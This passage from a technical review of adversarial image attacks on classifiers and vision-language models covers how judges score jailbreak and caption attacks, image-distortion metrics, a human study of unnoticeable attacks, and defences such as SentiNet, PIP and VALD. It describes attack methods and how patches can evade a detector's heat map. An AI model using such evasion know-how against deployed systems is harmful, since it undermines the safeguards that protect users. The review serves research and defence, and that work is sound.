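Nie and colleagues had three other language models repeat GPT-4o's scoring of V-Attack. In all eight comparisons, covering captions and questions on four attacked models, the highest and lowest judges' average scores differed by at most 0.033. Kwak and colleagues' three judges differed by 20 points on SAGA's results for Grok 4 Fast. The judges probably agreed more on V-Attack because they only had to check whether certain words or close synonyms appeared, while a similarity score requires much more judgment.

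Judges can agree on a wrong score if they all follow the same flawed rule. Neither study compared its judges with human raters.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares automated judges with human labels on 596 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce text it should refuse to write. Precision is the share of the judge's "successes" that people also counted as successes, and recall is the share of human-labeled successes that the judge found. Three general language models used as judges had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94 but recalls of only 0.06 to 0.65. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974.

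These figures determine how far a reported rate is from the true one:

$$\text{reported rate}=\text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

If an attack's true success rate is 50%, the trained classifier would measure it as 58%. A judge with a precision of 0.9 would measure it as 36% if its recall were 0.65 and as 3% if its recall were 0.06.

A judge's precision also depends on how often the attack works. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 5% of failures. If 50 of 100 attacks succeed, it accepts 45 real successes and 2.5 failures on average, for a precision of 95%. If only 5 succeed, it accepts 4.5 real successes and 4.75 failures, and precision falls to 49%. Low success rates, such as those on the most resistant commercial models, are therefore especially uncertain.

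Repeated attempts make false successes more likely. Jailbreak studies often count an attack as successful if the judge accepts any one of many responses. A judge that wrongly accepts 2% of failures has an 87% chance of accepting at least one of 100 failed attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. FOA-Attack's second attempt causes a milder version of this problem, because the judge gets two chances to accept a failure.

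Jailbreak judges detect harmful text rather than objects in a caption, so their error rates may not apply to judges of captions. Checking a caption judge against human labels would be easy. People could label a few hundred responses, and the study could report the judge's precision and recall alongside the attack's success rates.

### Measuring collateral change

To measure collateral change, the experimenter asks the model questions about both the chosen object and the rest of the unaltered image, and keeps the questions it answers correctly. After the attack, the experimenter asks those questions again, each in a separate conversation, and records the results for the object and for the rest of each image.

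The following invented example covers 100 attacks.

| | Other content intact | Other content spoiled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen object changed | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Chosen object unchanged | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

A study of 100 attacks that checked only the targeted object would report 60% success. But 25 of those 60 attacks also damaged other content, so only 35 were aimed successfully.

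As with IPGA-R, the two totals give only a range for this number, here from 25 to 60. Multiplying the two rates gives 39%, which would be right only if the outcomes were independent. Here, failed attacks did less damage, leaving other content intact in 30 of 40 cases, compared with 35 of 60 for attacks that changed the object.

The result also depends on how many questions are asked. If an attack spoils the model's answer about one of five other objects, asking about one object at random detects the damage 20% of the time. Asking about all five always detects it, but raises the chance of mistaking the model's ordinary inconsistency for damage. If each answer has a 3% chance of changing without any attack, at least one of the five changes 14% of the time. Asking the questions twice about the unaltered image would measure this background rate.

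Some changes follow from the intended one and should not count as collateral change. If the attack turns a dog into a cat, for example, "the dog's collar" should become "the cat's collar". The experimenter has to decide before the attack which answers may change. The questions should also mention a few objects that are not in the picture, because an attack can make the model report an object that isn't there even when it still recognizes every real one.

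### Six measures of image change

Three common measures depend only on the size of the pixel changes. If $\delta_i$ is the change to one of the image's $n$ pixel values, then

$$L_1=\frac1n\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad L_2=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{L_2}.$$

Dividing by $n$ makes distances comparable across images of different sizes. Four changes of 4 brightness steps give $L_1$ and $L_2$ distances of 4. Changes of 8, 8, 0 and 0 also give an $L_1$ distance of 4, but an $L_2$ distance of 5.7, because squaring gives large changes more weight.

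PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the $L_2$ distance in decibels, and higher values mean a smaller change. The two $L_2$ distances in the example correspond to 36.1 and 33.1 dB. Because PSNR and $L_2$ are almost the same measurement, SAGA's leads on both should count as one result.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images. For windows with means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

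$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}.$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the image's score is the average over all windows. If an attack adds random noise with a standard deviation of 8 steps, SSIM falls to about 0.48 in a uniform patch of clear sky but stays at 0.98 in grass whose brightness has a standard deviation of 40. Unlike PSNR, SSIM therefore reflects the fact that texture hides noise.

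LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the features that a trained network computes from each image. Chen and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}d\left(f^l_{hw},\hat f^l_{hw}\right),$$

where $f^l_{hw}$ and $\hat f^l_{hw}$ are the original and altered images' features at one position in layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $d$ is a distance. The standard version also weights the feature channels to match human judgements. Lower values mean more similar images.

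BRISQUE uses only the altered image. It measures how each pixel's brightness differs from its surroundings, compares the statistics of these differences with those of ordinary photographs, and predicts a quality score, where lower is better. Like FID, it cannot show whether an image still resembles its original.

### Why whole-image averages flatter local attacks

All these measures except BRISQUE average over positions, so an unchanged background improves the score. Suppose an attack changes 5% of the image, with an $L_2$ distance of 16 steps inside that region, which gives a PSNR of 24 dB there. Over the whole image, the mean squared error is 20 times smaller, so PSNR rises by $10\log_{10}20$, or 13 dB, to 37 dB. A perturbation spread over every pixel would need an $L_2$ distance of only 3.6 steps to get the same score.

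SSIM has the same problem. If it is 0.48 inside the region and 1 elsewhere, the average is about 0.97, which looks nearly perfect even though the patch may be obvious. A study of a local attack should therefore report each measure inside the altered region as well as over the whole image.

### How SCOOTER defines and tests an unnoticeable attack

Style and diffusion attacks often have no pixel limit, and their researchers have to show in some other way that people don't notice the change. *SCOOTER* provides a definition and a standard human study for such unrestricted attacks. The definition starts with an image that has exactly one correct label, which the model gives. An altered version, made by a method with no $L_p$ limit on the pixels, is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

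1. People still give the altered image the same label as the original.
2. The model gives a different label.
3. People's average rating of how modified the altered images look differs from their rating of real images by no more than a tolerance $\Delta$.

Each image must have only one correct label, so that an attack does not count as successful when the classifier switches between two correct labels, such as "starfish" and "sea anemone" for a photograph that shows both. The third condition compares altered images with others from the same source instead of with an ideal photograph, so an attack on old, grainy pictures can produce grainy pictures and still meet it.

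The researchers built a test set of 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each show one ImageNet object, and checked them by hand for watermarks, filters and other existing edits. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations of up to 4 brightness steps, so an attack usually had to make larger changes to succeed.

Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The images were assigned at random, so participants usually could not compare an altered image with its original. Six further items tested their attention. Before starting, they had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs. Of 599 people invited, 346 completed the study and passed all the checks.

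The study uses an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test with only a few participants might find no significant difference even for an attack that most people would notice. In an equivalence test, the attack passes only if the data show that the difference is within a set tolerance. The researchers chose a tolerance of 0.2 after drawing millions of random groups of 50 participants and measuring how much the average rating of real images varied between groups.

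### How people rated six attacks

Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the entire image, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) gives each segment colours common for that kind of object. The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack is the latent-based attack described earlier. AdvPP samples images that are close to the original and likely to fool the classifier, and ACA searches the diffusion model's latent space.

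| Attack | Success rate | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the attacks came close to the tolerance of 0.2. AdvPP had the smallest difference but fooled the classifier on only 8% of images. SemanticAdv, the simplest attack, produced more natural-looking images than DiffAttack.

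Real images also received lower ratings in the AdvPP and ACA studies, where participants spent longer on each picture. When altered images are harder to spot, people become less sure about the real ones too. The difference between the ratings of real and altered images is therefore more informative than the rating of altered images alone.

A seventh study tested an attack designed to find the smallest perturbation that transfers to an unseen model. The attack's difference was 1.01, slightly better than AdvPP's, but it fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of images.

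The test of visibility was demanding because participants knew they were looking for modified pictures, and the resistant classifier may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than usual. However, participants saw only altered images that had fooled the classifier, so each attack was judged on a different set of pictures. The researchers also did not ask participants what each picture showed, so they did not test the first condition of their definition. This matters most for ACA, which often produced a new image that only vaguely resembled the original.

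### Automated measures against human ratings

The researchers also scored the attacks with eight automated measures and combined the rankings. NCF, which people found the easiest to spot, came first, and ACA came last. Some of this reversal may be due to sample size. A Fréchet distance, the kind of measure used in FID, tends to be larger when there are fewer images. NCF had about 2,700 successful images and a distance of 147, while AdvPP had 241 and a distance of 1,865.

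A second comparison avoids this problem by looking at individual images. The researchers calculated how closely the rankings of altered images from 15 measures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, matched people's ratings. TOPIQ, which uses a neural network to compare an image with its original, performed best overall. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and 0.10 for AdvPP, where 1 is perfect agreement. SSIM's correlation for SemanticAdv was only 0.07.

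Noise in the ratings lowers these correlations, since each DiffAttack image received only about two ratings. But AdvPP's images received about ten each, and no measure had a correlation above 0.10 on them. A good SSIM or LPIPS score is therefore weak evidence that people will not notice an attack.

GPT-4o did somewhat better as a rater. It gave positive ratings to 96% of real images and negative ratings to 89–95% of the images from four attacks. But it gave negative ratings to only 61% of ACA images and 29% of AdvPP images, although people on average rated both as modified. Rating all 2,966 images with GPT-4o would cost about $5, compared with $293 for a human study. It can screen out obvious attacks at low cost, but a positive rating does not show that people would be fooled. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

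### Controls for a fair test of aiming

An experiment must isolate the effect of the choice of region to show that aiming helped. The attacks being compared need equal budgets, meaning the same limit per pixel, the same number of steps or queries, and the same number of attempts. Studies often compare attacks with unequal budgets, as with the IAP patch and masked PGD.

Studies should also run the same attack without its mask. If a white-box attack does worse without its mask, the fixed-budget argument implies that the unmasked search was too weak to serve as a baseline. Many studies, including FineFool, instead compare their masked attack with a different unmasked method, so the result also reflects every other difference between the two methods.

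Perturbing a random region of equal area, for comparison, tests whether the attention map chose a good place. The region should also have the same shape, because scattered pixels and a solid block can have different effects. Shifting the attention mask to another part of the image preserves both area and shape. This control is often missing, although SAGA includes a version of it and reports a lead of only about two points for high-attention regions.

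Replacing the attention map with a segmentation mask tests whether the map adds anything beyond the object's location. If the mask works equally well, the attacker does not need the map. This is probably the most neglected control, and even the SAGA study did not include it.

Visibility studies should keep failed attacks in the sample. Suppose one attack succeeds on 10 of 100 images and all 10 look natural, while another succeeds on 60 of the same 100 and 40 of those look natural. The first attack looks better if only successes are counted, by 100% to 67%, even though the second produces four times as many natural-looking successes. AdvCam's human study and *SCOOTER* both showed people only successful attacks.

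The competition run by Chen and colleagues counted failed attacks in the total score, at zero points each. Five people judged whether each successful image had kept its meaning and rated its quality out of 5. An image whose meaning had changed also scored zero, and any other success scored its quality rating divided by 5. The winning team scored 2,210 points on 5,000 images and the runner-up 2,114. The winners reported an average quality of 2.85 for their own images and 2.3 for the runner-up's, which implies success rates of about 78% and 92%. The runner-up therefore fooled the classifier more often, but with worse-looking images. A combined score doesn't show this difference, so a study that uses one should also report quality and success rate separately.

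## Detecting and resisting perturbations aimed at one region

Some defenders train a network so that attacks change its attention map less, and others use the map to check incoming images for signs of tampering. This work began with convolutional classifiers, and similar defences now exist for vision-language models.

### Training a network to hold its attention

Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, first measured how an attack changes Grad-CAM maps. They took 38,245 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly and attacked each with a single gradient step, which changed the model's label for 74.1%. They compared the five brightest of each map's 64 cells before and after the attack, dividing the number of shared cells by the number in either set. The overlap averaged 0.39 for successful attacks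 and 0.57 for failed ones.

This is a correlation, and other evidence suggests that moving the map matters less than the correlation implies. When Wu and colleagues added a term to the attack that rewarded moving the map, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 3.8% to 3.3% with one attack and from 13.6% to 10.8% with another.

Their defence builds on adversarial training, which teaches the network to give attacked images their correct labels. It adds two losses. The rectification loss blanks out the area that Grad-CAM marks in an image $x$, giving $x^m$, and rewards a large change in the network's prediction $f$:

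$$L_r=-\left(\lVert f(x)-f(x^m)\rVert_2+\lVert f(x_{adv})-f(x_{adv}^m)\rVert_2\right).$$

Suppose the network gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. If blanking the area changes this to 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is only 0.14, so the network must also be using evidence outside the area. If the result is 0.3 and 0.7, the distance is 0.85. Training pushes the map toward areas that give larger distances. However, the loss does not include the object's location, so a network that recognises boats by the water around them could achieve a low loss with a map that covers the water.

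The preservation loss penalises any difference between the Grad-CAM maps $g$ of the original and attacked images:

$$L_p=\lVert g(x)-g(x_{adv})\rVert_1 .$$

The table shows accuracy under attack. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Images and attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With attention losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, three-step FGSM | 12.6% | 10.9% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | 0% | 0.02% | 0.36% |
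| MNIST, 100-step PGD, trained on weaker attacks | 0% | 0.36% | 71.6% |
| MNIST, 100-step PGD, trained on PGD | 0% | 88.4% | 90.1% |

The large gains are hard to attribute to the attention losses, because the networks with those losses also trained on images that had been through two rounds of attack. On CIFAR-10, adding the second round raised accuracy under an iterative attack from 6.0% to 71.5%. But removing either attention loss lowered accuracy, so the losses probably help somewhat. The last row gives the fairest comparison, with a gain of 1.7 points, though the digits in those images fill most of the frame and leave little background for attention to shift to.

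### Attention transfer

The preservation loss compares two maps from the network being trained, so it is zero if both are wrong in the same way. Li, Feng and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness via Attention Transfer*, use a fixed reference instead. A normally trained "teacher" network supplies the Grad-CAM map for the correct class, and the "student" learns to match it on both the original and the attacked image:

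$$L_{at}=\lVert A_T(x)-A_S(x_{adv})\rVert_2+\lVert A_T(x)-A_S(x)\rVert_2 .$$

If the teacher's map is (1, 0) and the student's is (0, 1) for both images, the preservation loss is zero but the transfer loss is about 2.8. Using the correct class's map also makes sense, because PGD distorted that map in Kotyan and Vargas's examples.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness steps, the student had 63.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.9% for ordinary PGD training and 51.6% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-100, the student had 28.7% accuracy, compared with 24.1% for PGD training.

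On CIFAR-100, doubling the attack from 10 to 20 steps cut the student's accuracy from 35.0% to 28.7%, while the PGD-trained model's accuracy fell by less than one point. This could mean that the student's gradients are harder to follow, in which case a better attack would cause more errors. Li and colleagues argue against this with plots showing a smooth loss around two test images, but they left gradient-free attacks to future work.

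### The same losses in CLIP

In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) ran a harder test of the same idea by fine-tuning CLIP with two losses that have the same structure as the attention transfer loss. They compute the attention map with a simple form of cross-modal attention, multiplying each patch's features by the vector for the correct class name.

The table gives average accuracy on 16 datasets with changes of at most 1 brightness step. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including one that needs no gradients.

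| Version of CLIP | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training only | 28.8% | 28.3% |
| Best earlier defence | 32.5% | 30.8% |
| With text-guided attention losses | 42.1% | 30.9% |

Under AutoAttack, the lead over the best earlier defence shrinks from 9.6 points to 0.1. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the limited improvement, and they used a lower weight for one of the losses in that experiment. Attention transfer may have the same weakness, since its published results come only from gradient attacks.

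Their ablations are also discouraging for Grad-CAM. Using it in place of the text-guided map gave 29.47% under PGD, almost the same as the 29.45% with no attention loss. Even with the text-guided map, matching the maps of attacked images added only about 2 points, while matching the maps of unaltered images added 10.

### Testing a suspicious region with SentiNet

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) leaves the network unchanged and checks each incoming image for a universal patch, a conspicuous pattern that produces the same wrong label on almost any picture. Such a patch should therefore also control the label when moved to another image.

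SentiNet works in four steps:

1. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keeps everything above 15% of the maximum. It also makes versions of this region that leave out areas supporting other likely classes.
2. It pastes the region onto about 100 clean images and counts how many take on the suspicious label.
3. It fills the same region with random noise, pastes that onto the clean images, and records the network's average confidence.
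4. It flags the image if the two numbers together fall outside the range for ordinary images.

The noise test is needed because a large region can change an image's label just by covering objects. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 images "toaster" when a region is pasted into them, but stays 80% confident in the original labels when the region is replaced with noise of the same shape. Then the pattern itself must be responsible. If confidence with noise drops to 20%, the region may just be hiding the objects.

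The detection rates below cover only attacks that fooled the network.

| Attack | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One digital patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two digital patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch, filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |
| Trigger for a network with tampered weights | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Trigger planted through training data | 85.0% | 13.1% |

The digital patches covered about a quarter of the image, so these results provide little evidence about small ones. Karmon and colleagues' patches covered only 2%, and in their images the pixel gradients often highlighted areas outside the patch. Checking an image took about 2.5 seconds, which Chou and colleagues considered too slow for driving.

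They also tested attackers who knew how SentiNet worked. An attacker who could change the whole image could reshape the heat map freely, but one confined to a patch could not move the bright area away from the patch. Patches could be made to avoid showing up on the map, but this weakened them, and only about 10% both avoided the map and fooled the classifier. The researchers warn that very large patches, scattered patches and patches made for a single image may still escape detection.

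### Overlaying the saliency map

In *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) propose a quicker check, which involves blending an image with its own Grad-CAM map and classifying the result. Emphasising the evidence for a correct label should not change the label, so a new label suggests an attack.

On VGG16, a 30% overlay caught 53.5% of FGSM images and 63.8% of Carlini–Wagner images, but it also changed the label of 21.8% of clean images. A 10% overlay combined with subtracting the average brightness caught 82.8% of FGSM images and 69.6% of Carlini–Wagner images, with 6.3% false alarms. The brightness change alone caught 82.8% and 63.8% with the same false alarm rate, so the overlay added nothing on FGSM and about 6 points on Carlini–Wagner. Ye and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

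### Defences for vision-language models

*PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) detects attacks by asking a vision-language model an irrelevant question, such as "Is there a clock?", and examining its attention to the image. When the model produces the first word of its answer, its attention to a clean image follows a regular pattern, whatever the picture shows. A simple classifier learns to distinguish this pattern from those of attacked images.

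When half the test images were attacked with the method used in training, PIP detected 96.5% of the attacked images, and 99% of the images it flagged had been attacked. It detected every image from an attack it had not been trained on, but also flagged 10% of clean images. With ten clean images for each attacked one, half its alarms were false. If one image in a thousand were attacked, about 99% of its alarms would be false.

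*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector that compares an image with many general text prompts and looks for unusual combinations of similarity scores. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also test it against attackers who know about the detector, and they describe these score profiles as a useful complementary signal.

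*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) compares a model's features for an image with those for ten slightly altered copies, made by cropping, masking pixels, blurring or JPEG compression. If the features are close, the model answers normally. Otherwise it captions every copy, and if the captions conflict, a language model combines the details that most of them share.

On three small open models, VALD detected 91% to 99.9% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of clean ones. On LLaVA, M-Attack lowered the similarity between the model's captions and the correct ones from 0.722 to 0.360, and VALD restored it to 0.673. Cropping alone left it at 0.359, because M-Attack already optimises over random crops. An attacker could optimise over VALD's whole mixture of changes instead, which Kadvil and colleagues did not test.

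Kadvil and colleagues also did not test attacks on a single object, which could be harder to catch. Most of the few attacks VALD missed barely changed the caption, and the team counted these as unsuccessful. But a local attack may succeed by changing just one word, such as "dog" to "cat". If "cat" appears in the captions of most copies, the combined caption will keep it. Something similar happened with a noisy picture of two motorcycles, where the captions of most copies mentioned a third and the final caption included it.

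Other defences try to repair the image or the model's response to it. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) adds a counter-perturbation to each incoming image. *FPT-Noise* (2025) adjusts the strength of such noise for each image, and reports raising CLIP's average accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.07% to 56.86%. However, *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) found that existing defences of this kind degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) removes the part of cross-modal attention that links function words to the image.

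### Which aimed attacks each defence should catch

Only SentiNet's results on patches come from a direct test of an attack confined to one region. The other entries in the table are inferences from how the defences work.

| Attack | Attention-based training | SentiNet | PIP | VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated patch | Uncertain | Yes, if universal (tested) | Uncertain | Unlikely if large |
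| Faint masked perturbation | Yes, within the training budget | Unlikely | Likely | Likely, unless the caption barely changes |
| Natural-looking style | Unlikely | Unlikely | Uncertain | Unlikely |
| Attention change with no fixed location | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |

Training is easiest to justify as a defense against faint masked perturbations. For the same perturbation budget, a network's accuracy under the worst masked attack cannot be lower than under the worst unmasked one. This guarantee is only as reliable as the attack used to measure robustness. SentiNet should usually miss these perturbations, because faint noise computed for one photograph will rarely determine the label a network gives another.

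A natural-looking style can exceed any pixel budget used in training, and the style-feature attack by Xu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to almost zero. Rust or paint also survives blurring and compression, so VALD's copies would probably all produce the same wrong answer. SentiNet might detect a small stain that works on many objects, but AdvCam computes its pattern for one particular object. The saliency overlay is hard to place in any row because its tests covered only ordinary whole-image attacks.

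Attacks that scatter attention leave SentiNet no single region to cut out. Attention-based training is the most direct defence against them, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested it against an attack such as AoA. Ordinary adversarial training is not enough, since most networks trained this way had high error rates on DAmageNet. *Forbid Your Attention* (2026) removes a multimodal model's attention by altering the image's frequencies. When tested against adversarial fine-tuning, frequency filtering, random transformations and consistency checks, it still outperformed rival attacks, but this does not show how much the defences weakened it.

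The results for SentiNet, attention rectification, attention transfer and the saliency overlay all come from older convolutional networks. Yu, Kadvil, Vashagh and their colleagues compare their methods with other defences but do not retest these four on current models. Yu and colleagues' Grad-CAM experiment on CLIP comes closest to a retest, and the map made no difference in it.
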